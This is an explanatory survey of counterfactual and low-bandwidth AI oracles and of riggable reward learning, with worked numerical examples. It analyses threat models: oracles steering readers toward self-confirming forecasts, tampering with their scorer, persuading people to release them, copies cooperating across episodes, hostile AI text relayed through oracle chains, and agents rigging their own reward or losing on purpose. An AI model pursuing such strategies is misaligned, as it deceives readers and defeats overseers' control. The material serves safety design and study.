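Var(F | E) is the variance of the outcome when nobody reads the answer. The answer can't change this variance, so the oracle can no longer gain by making the world more predictable, as the bank run forecaster could. The last term is zero when o = 𝔼[F | E] and negative otherwise, so the best answer is the average outcome when nobody reads it. For example, if a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8 when nobody reads the forecast, the best answer is 6, with an expected score of −4, while an answer of 7 has an expected score of −5.

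The erasure probability can be small without changing the best answer. If erasures happen in 1% of episodes, people can read the answers in the other 99%. However, the oracle then gets little data to learn from, which matters when it is trained over many episodes.

The oracle must not be able to influence the random draw. With the score above, an unscored episode is worth 0 and a scored one is usually worth less than 0, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by preventing erasures. Adding a constant to the score can make scored episodes worth more than unscored ones, and the oracle would then gain by causing erasures.

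Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states the central condition for an oracle that predicts the next observation in a series. If the prediction is erased, then for the same history, changing the prediction must not change the probability of any next observation. Armstrong says this holds if the setup is well designed and no information leaks out. He also shows that the oracle doesn't need a reward. A program that learns to continue sequences can receive a special marker whenever its prediction is erased, and then make every prediction as if the marker were present.

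*Conditional forecasts* are similar. In the Covid example, a forecaster could say what will happen with and without distancing. Boeken and colleagues show that both statements can be correct, because the forecast influences the outcome only through the policy. But the usual scoring can still reward a dishonest forecaster, because the forecast influences which policy is chosen and therefore which statement is scored. A forecaster might steer policymakers toward the policy whose result is easier to predict. The counterfactual oracle avoids this because its forecasts are conditional on an erasure, and the random draw alone decides whether an erasure happens.

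### The 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke tested the design on a small forecasting task with 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the company makes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. A higher forecast therefore raises profits, as it might by attracting investors. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units.

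During training, the network's error on unread answers fell to zero. Its error on read answers stayed above zero because it accurately predicted what would have happened if nobody had read them.

Company 20 has an unread profit of 6, so the trained oracle predicts 6. If people read this prediction, the profit is

0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8

The forecast is then 1.8 too low, and more training wouldn't correct it.

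An oracle scored on read answers would end up somewhere else. If it predicted 7.8 next time, the profit would be 8.88. Predicting 8.88 would lead to a profit of about 9.53, and so on, with smaller and smaller increases. The process settles where the prediction p equals the profit it produces:

p = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × p, so p = 4.2 / 0.4 = 10.5

Armstrong and O'Rorke don't report this figure, which comes from solving their formula. A forecast of 10.5 would be perfectly accurate once published, but it is 75% higher than the profit the company would have made without the forecast.

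The settling point depends heavily on how strongly readers react. If the profit included 90% of the prediction instead of 60%, an accurate published forecast would be 42, seven times the profit if nobody read it. At 100%, no published forecast could be accurate, because the profit would always be 4.2 higher than the prediction. The counterfactual oracle would predict 6 in each case.

The experiment shows that a simple network can learn the right answers when it is rewarded only for answers nobody reads. It is weak evidence that the design would contain a capable system, because readers in the experiment follow a fixed formula, no answer can free the oracle, and the network cannot interfere with its scorer. The safety claim therefore depends on the derivation and its assumptions.

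### What the answer means once someone reads it

Someone who reads the forecast of 6 learns what the company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the forecast describes the wrong world. Once people have read it, the condition that nobody reads it is false, as they knew it would be when they asked. The objection matters most when readers' reactions strongly affect the outcome.

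The paper favors asking what will happen once someone has read the answer, but acknowledges that this question usually has several correct answers, as in the bank run example, and that choosing between them is itself an action. An oracle that chose between 10% and 90% would in effect be choosing whether the bank was likely to survive. An oracle that forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer has no such choice, but readers have to work out for themselves how their reactions will change the outcome.

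For warnings, it is often best to ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that when people ask an oracle to identify future risks, they want predictions that will prove false because someone acted on them. For example, an oracle might report that a dam would fail next winter if nobody read the report, and engineers could then repair the dam. An oracle scored on answers that people had read would lose points when its warning led them to prevent the failure, so it might score better by predicting a failure that no one could prevent.

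Armstrong suggests measuring possible manipulation by having the same oracle predict the next observation with and without assuming an erasure, then comparing the two predictions. If they are close, publishing the forecast probably makes little difference, but if they are far apart, the ordinary forecast may be strongly influencing its readers. For company 20, the two predictions would be 6 and 10.5. However, the comparison requires producing the ordinary, self-confirming forecast, the one that might be dangerous to read. An automatic system could perhaps report only the size of the difference.

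Some later proposals ask the counterfactual question without physically erasing any answers. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025), citing Armstrong and O'Rorke, describes asking an AI how likely an event is on the assumption that its output has no influence, for example because someone deletes it immediately. A second copy of the AI can then judge whether showing the answer to people would cause harm. In "Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems", the erasures happen only within the oracle's planning model. These versions don't lose any answers to erasure, but they depend on the AI's ability to reason correctly about a situation that may never have occurred. "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" warns that if the assumption contradicts the AI's training data, any probability could appear valid. With real erasures, the oracle can learn directly from cases in which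 nobody read its answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to remove the feedback from published forecasts. Developers would train a predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for the effects of its published predictions. They also couldn't use errors observed after release to choose between versions of the predictor, since this would favor versions whose forecasts made themselves true. They could, however, record the observed consequences of a prediction as data for a future training run. The predictor could still forecast the effects of publishing an answer. When several forecasts would each be correct if published, a separate program, rather than the predictor, would choose between them using criteria that people could inspect. The counterfactual oracle avoids this choice. The paper argues for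 the approach mathematically, but only states requirements for some parts of the system, including the program that prepares the data, and leaves others to meet them.

### What the design assumes

Armstrong and O'Rorke's argument depends on an automatic scorer that the oracle can't manipulate. Erasure keeps people from reading the answer, but the scoring program still has to process it. If some string of text could make that program crash or record the maximum reward, it would earn more than any honest forecast, so the oracle would have an incentive to attack the scorer instead of giving an answer that frees it. Restricting answers to a number within a fixed range allows far fewer such attacks than accepting free text does. The source of the outcome data also needs protection, since a false profit figure would affect the score just as much as a faulty program.

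The oracle's reward must also come only from the current episode. Suppose training credited today's answer with rewards from later episodes. The answer that frees the oracle would earn nothing today, but people would read it and release the oracle, which could then collect the maximum reward tomorrow. Subtler strategies would also earn more reward, such as an answer that led people to ask easier questions in future. The designers therefore have to train the oracle on each episode separately, which is myopic optimization with a whole episode in place of a single step. Using several oracles raises a related problem, because one oracle's readable answer could affect the world in which another is scored.

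Finally, the question has to resolve without anyone using the answer. A forecast of next week's share price meets this condition because the price will be available whether or not anyone reads the forecast, and a program can compare the two numbers.

Suppose doctors instead ask the oracle for a drug to cure a particular disease, and the draw erases its answer. Nobody knows which drug the oracle named, so no patient takes it and there is no result to show whether it works. To score the answer, someone would have to set up a process that tries the drug after an erasure, perhaps an automated laboratory that makes and tests it without showing anyone what it is.

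But this would let the answer influence the world again. The outcome F would now result from the treatment the oracle chose, so step 3 of the derivation would no longer hold. The best answer would be whatever substance got the highest score from the laboratory, even one that interfered with its measurements. The design therefore suits forecasts much better than requests for plans or inventions. For answers that people need to try out, Armstrong and O'Rorke offer a separate design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a limited set of permitted answers.

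## Training and using counterfactual oracles: objections and replies

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) describes both of its designs as safe and useful. Wei Dai wrote that this "seems wrong or misleading" in a 2019 post on an AI safety forum, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. He thought the counterfactual oracle deals with self-confirming predictions but leaves several other dangers in place. Some objections concern how the oracle learns, and others what it can safely or usefully predict.

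### Learning from erased answers

The derivation of the best answer describes an ideal maximizer of reward. A real oracle has to learn, and only the erased answers teach it anything. Dai therefore restates the design as *supervised learning*, in which a program trains on examples that come with a correct answer, the *label*, and adjusts itself to reduce the distance between its output and the label, the *loss*. His version has four features:

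- during a training episode, only an automatic system handles the output, and it computes a simple distance from the label;
- the oracle's output has no influence on the label, although the people who produce the label may look at the question;
- the oracle keeps learning for as long as people use it, so it can adjust when the world changes;
- a random draw selects the training episodes, and an erasure just means that the draw has selected this one.

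Dai credits the safety researcher Paul Christiano with the same idea under another name. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes two problems with the usual practice of labelling data, training a system on it and then using the system. The world may change after the data is collected, or the data may contain coincidental patterns that later fail to hold. *Counterfactual oversight* instead labels a random subset of the cases the system meets in use, chosen only after the system has made its decision. A system that can't predict which cases will be labelled can't behave differently on them, so its record on those cases is good evidence about the rest.

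This guarantee concerns averages. If an oracle is wrong 2% of the time, scoring 1,000 answers will reveal about 20 errors. But if erasures happen 1% of the time, a single disastrous answer has a 99% chance of being read.

Learning this way is slow. At an erasure probability of 1%, collecting 1,000 training examples takes about 100,000 questions. At 100 questions a day, that is almost three years, and for much of that time people would be reading the answers of a poorly trained oracle. At 10%, it takes about 10,000 questions. People lose about 1,000 answers in both cases, but at 1% the losses are spread over more questions. Developers could speed up training by erasing every answer at first and lowering the probability later, though Christiano's guarantee would then cover only the later period. The oracle also adapts slowly to change, and Dai warns that one built with 2019 techniques might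 perform very badly while it was adjusting.

The zero reward for read answers causes a smaller problem. In the policy gradient formula, a reward of zero leaves the policy unchanged, but practical versions usually subtract an average reward first, so a zero does change the policy. These changes cancel out on average, because the random draw that decides whether an answer is erased doesn't depend on the answer. But if only 1% of answers are erased, there are about 99 such changes for every informative one. The simple remedy is to skip the update when people read the answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke's network for the 26 companies worked this way, learning only from erased answers.

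So the learning objection is mostly about cost. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, raised a more basic one in a comment on Dai's post: the scorer is a physical machine, and a system that looks for low loss might find a way to interfere with it. Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't search for such behavior. With squared error, each update is proportional to

(F − o) · ∇θ o

where o is the answer, F the label and θ the adjustable numbers in the network. The update moves the answer toward the label and gives no credit for moving the label or breaking the scorer.

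The remaining question is what the finished network pursues, which researchers call *inner alignment*. One network might try to minimize its true distance from the label, and another might try to minimize the number that the scorer records. If neither could tamper during training, they would give the same answers throughout it, and only the second would attack the scorer later. Dai then noticed that even the first might try to change the label. He concluded that developers need a network that minimizes its error as though it had no influence on the label, even when it has some, and he called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". His post had originally said that supervised training rules out reward hacking, and he added a note saying he had changed his mind. Turner's objection therefore holds against a capable network whose aims nobody can inspect, but it is much weaker against something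 like the 128-unit network that forecast company profits.

### Other oracles that people do read

An erasure hides one oracle's answer. If people then put the same question to a second oracle and read what it predicts, the outcome again depends on a forecast. Armstrong and O'Rorke warn against this. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasure events of the two oracles. The first oracle's best answer is

𝔼[F | E₁]

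but the people asking want to know

𝔼[F | E₁, E₂]

which is the average outcome when nobody reads either answer.

Company 20 from their experiment shows how much this matters. It earns 6 if nobody reads a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if people do. Suppose that after an erasure the owners always ask a second oracle, which correctly answers 6, and that they read this answer 99% of the time. The profit is then usually 7.8, so the first oracle's best answer is

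0.99 × 7.8 + 0.01 × 6 ≈ 7.78

Now suppose that the owners ask another identical oracle after every erasure, however many there are. The best answer x then has to satisfy

x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01x, so x = 10.5

This is exactly the self-confirming forecast that the design was meant to avoid. (Armstrong and O'Rorke give the profit of 7.8 themselves; the 7.78 and the 10.5 follow from their profit formula.)

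A single organization can follow a rule against asking again. It can also put many questions under one draw, since Armstrong and O'Rorke allow a reward that sums the scores for several questions and is given only if the shared erasure happens. Separate organizations are harder to manage. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that several groups, each using independent draws, might build counterfactual oracles to predict the stock market. Each oracle would then learn from episodes in which the others' forecasts were public.

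With two such groups, an erasure probability of 1% each, and readers who respond to whichever forecast remains, the equation for company 20 becomes

x = 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01 × 6, so x ≈ 10.4

Both oracles' answers are hidden on only one question in 10,000, so almost all of the training data is contaminated. Each oracle would answer 6 if both groups used the same random draw, but rival traders have little reason to agree to that. The objection applies to any outcome that several parties forecast publicly and that their forecasts affect. People would most want a counterfactual oracle for these outcomes.

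### Whether the oracle looks beyond its own episode

Copies of an oracle might also cooperate without exchanging messages. Suppose that many copies run at once, each on its own question, and that people read nearly all of the answers. A copy whose answer is erased can't influence anything through that answer, but it may expect the other copies to reason as it does. If they all include a passage that leads readers to make the world more predictable, the copy with the erased answer has an easier outcome to forecast. Its choice to include the passage is evidence that the others will too, though it doesn't cause them to. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, raised this kind of cooperation in the discussion below Armstrong (2019), *Contest*, which offered prizes for good questions to ask an oracle.

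Armstrong replies to such worries that both designs are episodic, so the oracle aims only to do well in the current episode. This doesn't answer the argument about copies, in which the benefit arrives within the current episode. For that argument to fail, the oracle would have to count only what its own answer causes, which is nothing outside the scorer if the answer is erased. An episodic reward doesn't guarantee that the oracle reasons this way.

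Hubinger tried to remove the shared benefit by subtracting from each oracle's loss the average loss of the others, so that the copies couldn't all gain at once. But he then pointed out that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the oracle's answer, so gradient descent makes the same updates with or without it. The same training could produce a network that optimizes for one episode or for all of them.

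In the same discussion, Christiano called reasoning about what a reward-seeking oracle would want a "doomed game". He preferred to ask which network training would produce. If a network gives up some accuracy in one episode to help in another, its loss in the first episode rises, and gradient descent moves away from it. Commenting on Dai's post, he added that most learning algorithms in use roughly converge to optimizing reward within each episode.

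Other training methods could give a different result. One commenter imagined an algorithm that completely scrambles a network whenever it fails an episode and leaves it unchanged when it succeeds. This algorithm would tend, if run for long enough, to keep networks that set up their own success in later episodes. The commenter later agreed that gradient descent doesn't work like this, but thought that evolutionary algorithms might. Hubinger gave a more practical example, *population-based training*, which trains many networks side by side and keeps those that perform best over many episodes.

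Hubinger also thought that ordinary training could produce a network that plans past the end of an episode, because such a network might be simpler than one whose goals end at an artificial boundary. Dai doubted this for a supervised oracle, since training should keep reducing any such planning that reduces accuracy. Dai's argument seems stronger for a system that outputs a single number and takes no further steps. Hubinger's worry is more plausible for an agent that acts for a long time within each episode. Neither cited an experiment that would settle the question.

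### Predicting what a hostile AI would write

An oracle's answer can be dangerous even when it is an accurate prediction. One entrant in Armstrong's contest, posting as cousin_it, proposed that people commit to writing a message to their past selves a week after any erasure. The oracle would predict that message, which might contain scientific results or the locations of disasters, so people could learn a week early whatever they would most want to know.

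The same entrant described how this could go wrong. Suppose that, in the world where nobody reads the prediction, a hostile AI takes control during the week and writes the message. An accurate oracle predicts the AI's text, and people read it in a world where that AI doesn't exist yet. The text might, for instance, persuade them to build it. The oracle itself isn't manipulating anyone, and neither a secure scorer nor an episodic reward helps.

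Dai noted that the hostile AI must be willing to spend effort in its own world to gain power in a world where the random draw went the other way. Decision theorists discuss a similar choice called *counterfactual mugging*: whether to pay after losing a coin toss, given that someone willing to pay would have received a large reward for winning. It isn't obvious that an AI would reason this way, but writing a message would take it very little effort.

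Chains of oracles make the danger worse. The people who write next week's message may have read another oracle's prediction of a message from the week after, and so on. A hostile AI that arises decades from now could then pass a text back to the present one week at a time. Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, awarded $150 for identifying this "bucket chain" flaw.

People could break the chain by never using one oracle within the prediction range of another. A less restrictive rule, proposed in the discussion, is to stop using oracles after an erasure until the erased prediction's range has passed. The world being predicted then contains no later predictions to relay. With one question a day, a range of a week and erasures at 1%, the oracle would be idle for about 7 days out of every 107. But everyone who runs an oracle would have to follow the rule, and it would not protect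 against a hostile AI that arises within the week.

The danger depends on how likely a takeover already is. Suppose the chance is 1 in 10,000 in a given week, and the oracle draws each message at random according to the probability it assigns to that message. Then one predicted message has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from the hostile AI. If people read 1,000 separately drawn messages about that week, the chance that at least one is hostile rises to about 10%. The entrant concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers, especially as the risk from AI grows. Dai found this too categorical, because such an oracle might still be the best available option in some circumstances.

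The objection holds for long texts about periods when a takeover is a real possibility, but it is weak for a profit forecast of two or three digits, which leaves little room for a message. Dai lists a related danger that applies even to numbers. The oracle may predict that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training data, and so give whatever answer that party would reward.

### Questions worth asking

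Armstrong conceded that a counterfactual answer "might not even mean anything real to us", because it describes a world we don't live in. In the summer of 2019, he offered $1,000 for questions that would be safe and useful, with $350 for each of the two oracle designs and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work.

His own example was choosing which of a million AI safety projects to fund. People commit to respond to an erasure by funding two teams at random for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival. This avoids the problem that an erased recommendation can't be followed, and so can't be tested. But each team has only a 1 in 500,000 chance of being chosen, so the oracle would have to judge nearly every team from other teams' results.

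Asking an oracle to name an option also needs a different scoring formula. Suppose that it must name the company most likely to have the highest profit and give the probability, and that the penalty is squared error. If it names a company with a true chance of 50%, its expected penalty is 0.25. If it names a hopeless company with a 1% chance, the penalty is only about 0.01, so the oracle would name the hopeless one. Armstrong and O'Rorke use the score

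2oI − o²

instead, or another formula of the same family, where o is the stated probability and I is 1 if the named option comes true and 0 otherwise. For an option with true probability q, the best report is still o = q, but its expected score is now q². The likeliest option therefore scores highest.

Dai won the prize for counterfactual questions. One of his proposals has the oracle predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period if nobody saw the prediction. After an erasure, a program compares the predicted posts with those that readers ranked highest. The predicted posts let people read research before anyone has done it, and they should be about as safe as what colleagues would have written anyway. Dai noted that the comparison program might itself be open to attack. When another commenter asked what would happen if an AI wrote some of the posts to manipulate readers,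 he suggested predicting posts on a private forum within an AI safety research team instead.

According to Armstrong, the best entries all had the oracle predict what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. Christiano had described a version for machines that act. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that trades assets or operates heavy machinery has a very small probability of consulting a human before each action. Otherwise it does what it predicts the human would have told it to do.

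These proposals largely answer the objection about usefulness. The oracle's prediction concerns a world without its answer, but a proof or a research idea is equally valid in both worlds. People get human work early, which limits how much the oracle can add. They also have to do the work themselves whenever the answer is erased, since otherwise there is nothing to score the prediction against. Dai pointed out that a disaster severe enough to destroy the oracle's scorer never enters its training data, so the absence of such disasters from its forecasts would be falsely reassuring.

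Hubinger proposed a way to get answers that one person couldn't produce alone. When the oracle's answer was erased, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle would be scored on how closely it had predicted that person's answer. Dai worried that the oracle might then give help that made the person's answer easier to predict. Erasing the smaller answers too would prevent this, but if each of ten smaller answers had an independent 1% chance of being erased, all ten would be erased only once in 10²⁰ attempts. People would also have to do all the work themselves in those cases, which defeats the purpose.

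### Choosing from a short list

If people must act on an answer before anyone can score it, they can use the low-bandwidth oracle instead. Armstrong and O'Rorke give it a list of permitted answers, in the extreme case only yes and no, and check that the list contains nothing that could help the oracle escape. For open questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only answers shorter than that. People read the answer, act on it, and reward the oracle according to what happens.

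For example, the oracle might choose from a list of companies the one whose shares will do best next week. Its reward is

(n − r) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of companies and r is the rank of the chosen one at the end of the week. With five companies, the best earns 1, the second best 0.75 and the worst 0. For a choice between research projects, people can fund the oracle's suggestion and a randomly chosen project, and reward the oracle for the difference. Unlike the counterfactual oracle in Armstrong's funding example, this oracle gets its own recommendation tested every time.

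The answer can still influence the outcome, since investors may buy the shares that the oracle names. Armstrong and O'Rorke accept this when the question is *top answer preserving*, meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives one. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, because it then decides the outcome instead of predicting it.

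Short answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If people consider five bits safe, which allows 32 answers, they might ask two oracles for five bits each, and the combined answer would be one of 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rorke permit this only if people can score the first oracle before they run the second. An entry by sandfort combines the two designs by scoring each short answer only after an erasure. People can then run many such oracles in sequence, stopping at the first erasure. With ten oracles, each with a 1% chance of erasure, they would receive all ten answers about 90% of the time. As sandfort acknowledges, the individual oracles are no safer than before. By the tenth answer, restricting each oracle to a short list also does little to limit the combined message.

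Two entries shared the contest's prize for this design. Dai proposed asking where investigators would find evidence of the most serious crime now in progress, with the answer limited to a location and a type of place to search. William_S proposed using the oracle to help criticize plans. People list possible lines of thought about a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks one. They then spend equal time on its choice and on a random one, and judge which helped more. In both cases people check for themselves whether the answer was good, which protects them better than limiting the oracle to a short list of answers does.

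An oracle limited to a short list of answers can still have an incentive to pick a harmful one. In the contest discussion, cousin_it gave the example of an oracle that recommends courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI. If the AI would give the oracle the maximum reward after taking over, the oracle does best by recommending a different course of action. So the list is safe only if people could live with any answer on it.

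### Forecasts that people have to read

Many forecasts are useful only if they remain true after publication. A central bank, for example, wants its published inflation forecast to be right about an economy in which people have read it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns that a forecaster's attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if its forecast doesn't come true.

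Oesterheld and colleagues proved that changing the scoring formula helps only partly. They also considered a different standard, *performative stability*. A forecast is stable if it has the best expected score given the outcome probabilities that publishing it produces, with those probabilities held fixed. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the correct ones.

Ordinary supervised training comes close to this standard. In the contest discussion, Christiano described the usual procedure, in which developers gather data while the model is in use and then look for the settings that would have predicted those data best. This converges to a forecast that is correct once published, and he asked why that would be bad.

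In the bank run example, the formula of Oesterheld and colleagues gives a 47.6% chance of a run if the published forecast is 50%, and a 71.8% chance if it is 70%. If each new forecast copies the last observed probability, forecasts that start below 60% drift down to 10%, and those that start above 60% drift up to 90%. Both end points are accurate forecasts. The bank's survival therefore depends on where training started, which is better than deliberate steering but still not something depositors would choose.

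*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* proposes an oracle that reports a set of values, so that it doesn't have to choose between correct forecasts. This gives readers a somewhat less precise answer. In the bank example, a depositor would learn little from a set that covered both 10% and 90%.

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* considers the case where someone asks for a forecast of each available action and then chooses between them. Suppose a mayor is choosing between program A, which has a 60% chance of working, and program B, which has a 10% chance, and adopts whichever has the higher forecast of success. The forecaster receives a squared-error penalty for the adopted program only. Hudson's solution is to use two forecasters and score each one by the other's penalty minus its own. In the table, which uses invented numbers, both forecasters are honest about B, the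 rival is also honest about A, and the mayor acts on the higher of the two forecasts for each program.

| Forecast for A | Forecaster alone | Forecaster against an honest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | Mayor adopts A; expected penalty 0.24 | Mayor adopts A; expected reward 0 |
| 0% (false) | Mayor adopts B; expected penalty 0.09 | Mayor adopts A; expected reward −0.36 |

A lone forecaster does better by lying about A, because B's failure is easier to predict and nobody tests the lie. A forecaster that lies about A loses to an honest rival. Steering the mayor to B wouldn't give it an advantage, because a more predictable program lowers both penalties equally. If both forecasters lied about A, either could gain 0.36 by switching to the truth. Subtraction failed in Hubinger's proposal, but subtracting the rival's score works here because a forecast affects which program the mayor adopts,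 and therefore both penalties.

Hudson proves that this kind of competition removes the incentive to influence the choice and lets the decision-maker identify and take the action they prefer. In toy-environment experiments, training on the competitive score improved the accuracy of the forecasts and the results of the decisions, and it could remove manipulative behavior the forecasters had already learned.

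The argument is strongest when both forecasters know the same things. If one knows that B has a 10% chance and its rival honestly believes the chance is 40%, the better-informed forecaster expects to gain 0.09 if the mayor adopts B. It expects to gain nothing from A if the two agree about A, so it has a reason to steer the mayor toward B, the program its rival understands least.

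## Learning and planning from a fixed counterfactual

A counterfactual oracle only answers questions, so an answer can be kept hidden. An agent that works among people can't hide its actions, and if it is also learning from those people what they want, its actions can influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) extends the oracle's idea to this kind of agent by having it learn its goal from what people would have told it if it had followed a fixed policy, regardless of what it actually does.

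### Choosing which parent to ask

Their example is a child who will choose between banking and medicine by asking one parent. The two possible reward functions are R_B for becoming a banker and R_D for becoming a doctor. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child can earn a reward of 10 under R_B but only 1 under R_D. Either parent will give a definite answer, and the child then adopts the matching reward function.

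Suppose the child already knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". Asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1, so a child that maximizes reward asks its mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and it has chosen its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

To state this generally, let a *history* h be the full record of the agent's actions and observations, and let an *environment* μ be one way the world might respond to those actions. The agent starts with a prior ξ, which gives a probability to each environment. A reward-learning process ρ then gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) of each reward function R after each history. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value:

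V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

The policy affects this sum by influencing what happens and, through the history, which reward function scores it.

That second influence can make the agent accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 under both reward functions for asking the mother.

| Action | Reward under R_B | Reward under R_D | Function the child adopts | Value to the child |
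|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | R_B | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | R_D | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks its mother, because it compares the 9 in the first row with the 1 in the second.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable processes

e(h) is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A learning process is *unriggable* for a prior ξ if the expected value of e(h) is the same for every policy, starting from any point in the agent's history. If the choice of policy can change this expected value, the process is *riggable*.

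A stricter condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*. This requires a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ)

In words, the environment settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in.

The child's process can fall into any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

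| The child's belief before asking | Type of process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the coin toss case, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent, so it can't push the average toward banking. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", R_B has to be right with certainty if the child asks its mother, and R_D if it asks its father. No rule η can give both results for the same environment, so the process is influenceable.

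This can do damage, as another of the paper's examples shows. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. Each reward function has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap anyway, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

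### How the two properties are related

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Before the agent acts, the probability it expects to give an environment after seeing the evidence is just the probability it gives that environment now:

Σ_h P(h | π, ξ) · P(μ | h, ξ) = P(μ | ξ)

The right-hand side doesn't contain the policy. If reward functions depend only on the environment, their expected probabilities can't depend on the policy either.

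Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse (Theorem 4). For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable process, usually over a larger set of environments, with the same observation probabilities and the same average reward function after every history. Every policy has the same value under both processes, so the same policies are optimal.

For the child whose parents' answers are separate coin tosses, the construction gives these goals:

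- if both parents would say "banker", 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D;
- if both would say "doctor", 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B;
- if they would disagree, 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D.

A child who hears "banker" from its mother doesn't know what its father would say, so it averages the first and third goals, which gives R_B.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent learns a good goal. Neither parent asked for one that subtracts half of the child's success as a doctor. The theorem also covers the chess agent, so an agent with an uninfluenceable process could behave just as badly. The construction treats the toss after a swap and the toss without one as two separate facts about the world. An uninfluenceable process prevents the agent from steering what it learns, but someone still has to make sure that it learns about the right facts.

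Theorem 7 shows that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than some alternative under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, changing only the reward functions can make such a policy the best one. The child's willingness to accept the mother's penalty is therefore one case of a general weakness.

### Learning from a default policy

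Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their fix with an envelope. Suppose the designers tell an agent to pursue whatever goal someone wrote and put in the envelope an hour ago. The agent can't change that goal. If they tell it to pursue the goal that will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can put one there itself. They could instead tell it to pursue the goal that would have been there in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

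To apply this to any learning process ρ, the designers choose a default policy π₀ and define

P(R | η, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

For each environment, the new process takes the histories that the default policy would have produced and finds which reward functions the original process would have learned from them. The result depends on the environment and the default policy but not on the agent's actual policy, so the new process is uninfluenceable even if the original was riggable.

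The paper tests this in a grid of 12 squares. The money is just north of the agent's starting square and the stethoscope just south. The father is one step to the west and the mother two steps to the east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks nobody gives the two reward functions equal weight. The default policy is to walk east to the mother, so her answer is the correct one. The table compares an agent using the original process with one using the counterfactual version.

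| What the agent knows beforehand | Ordinary agent | Its own estimate | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are separate coin tosses | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
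| Parents agree, but on an unknown answer | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to its mother even though it could already predict her answer, because R_B becomes certain only once it hears that answer. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions. In the second row, the agent avoids asking because either parent's answer would remove the weight of one half it still gives to banking.

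The experiment shows that simple learners do fall into these traps. It gives little evidence about how hard the repair would be to build, because the agents received the correct probabilities for the parents' answers in advance. The third row also depends on the choice of default policy. If the default had been to visit the father, the ordinary agent would have scored the full 5.2, and by the same arithmetic an agent that asked the mother would have scored only 2.25.

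### Two copies of the world

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the counterfactual oracle with a *twin network*, a diagram that shows the actual world and a hypothetical one side by side. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world, so an arrow runs from the answer to the state of that world. The reward depends on the answer and on the state of the hypothetical world, where nobody reads the answer, so again no chain of arrows leads from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. The paper predicts that the same approach will solve incentive problems in many other settings.

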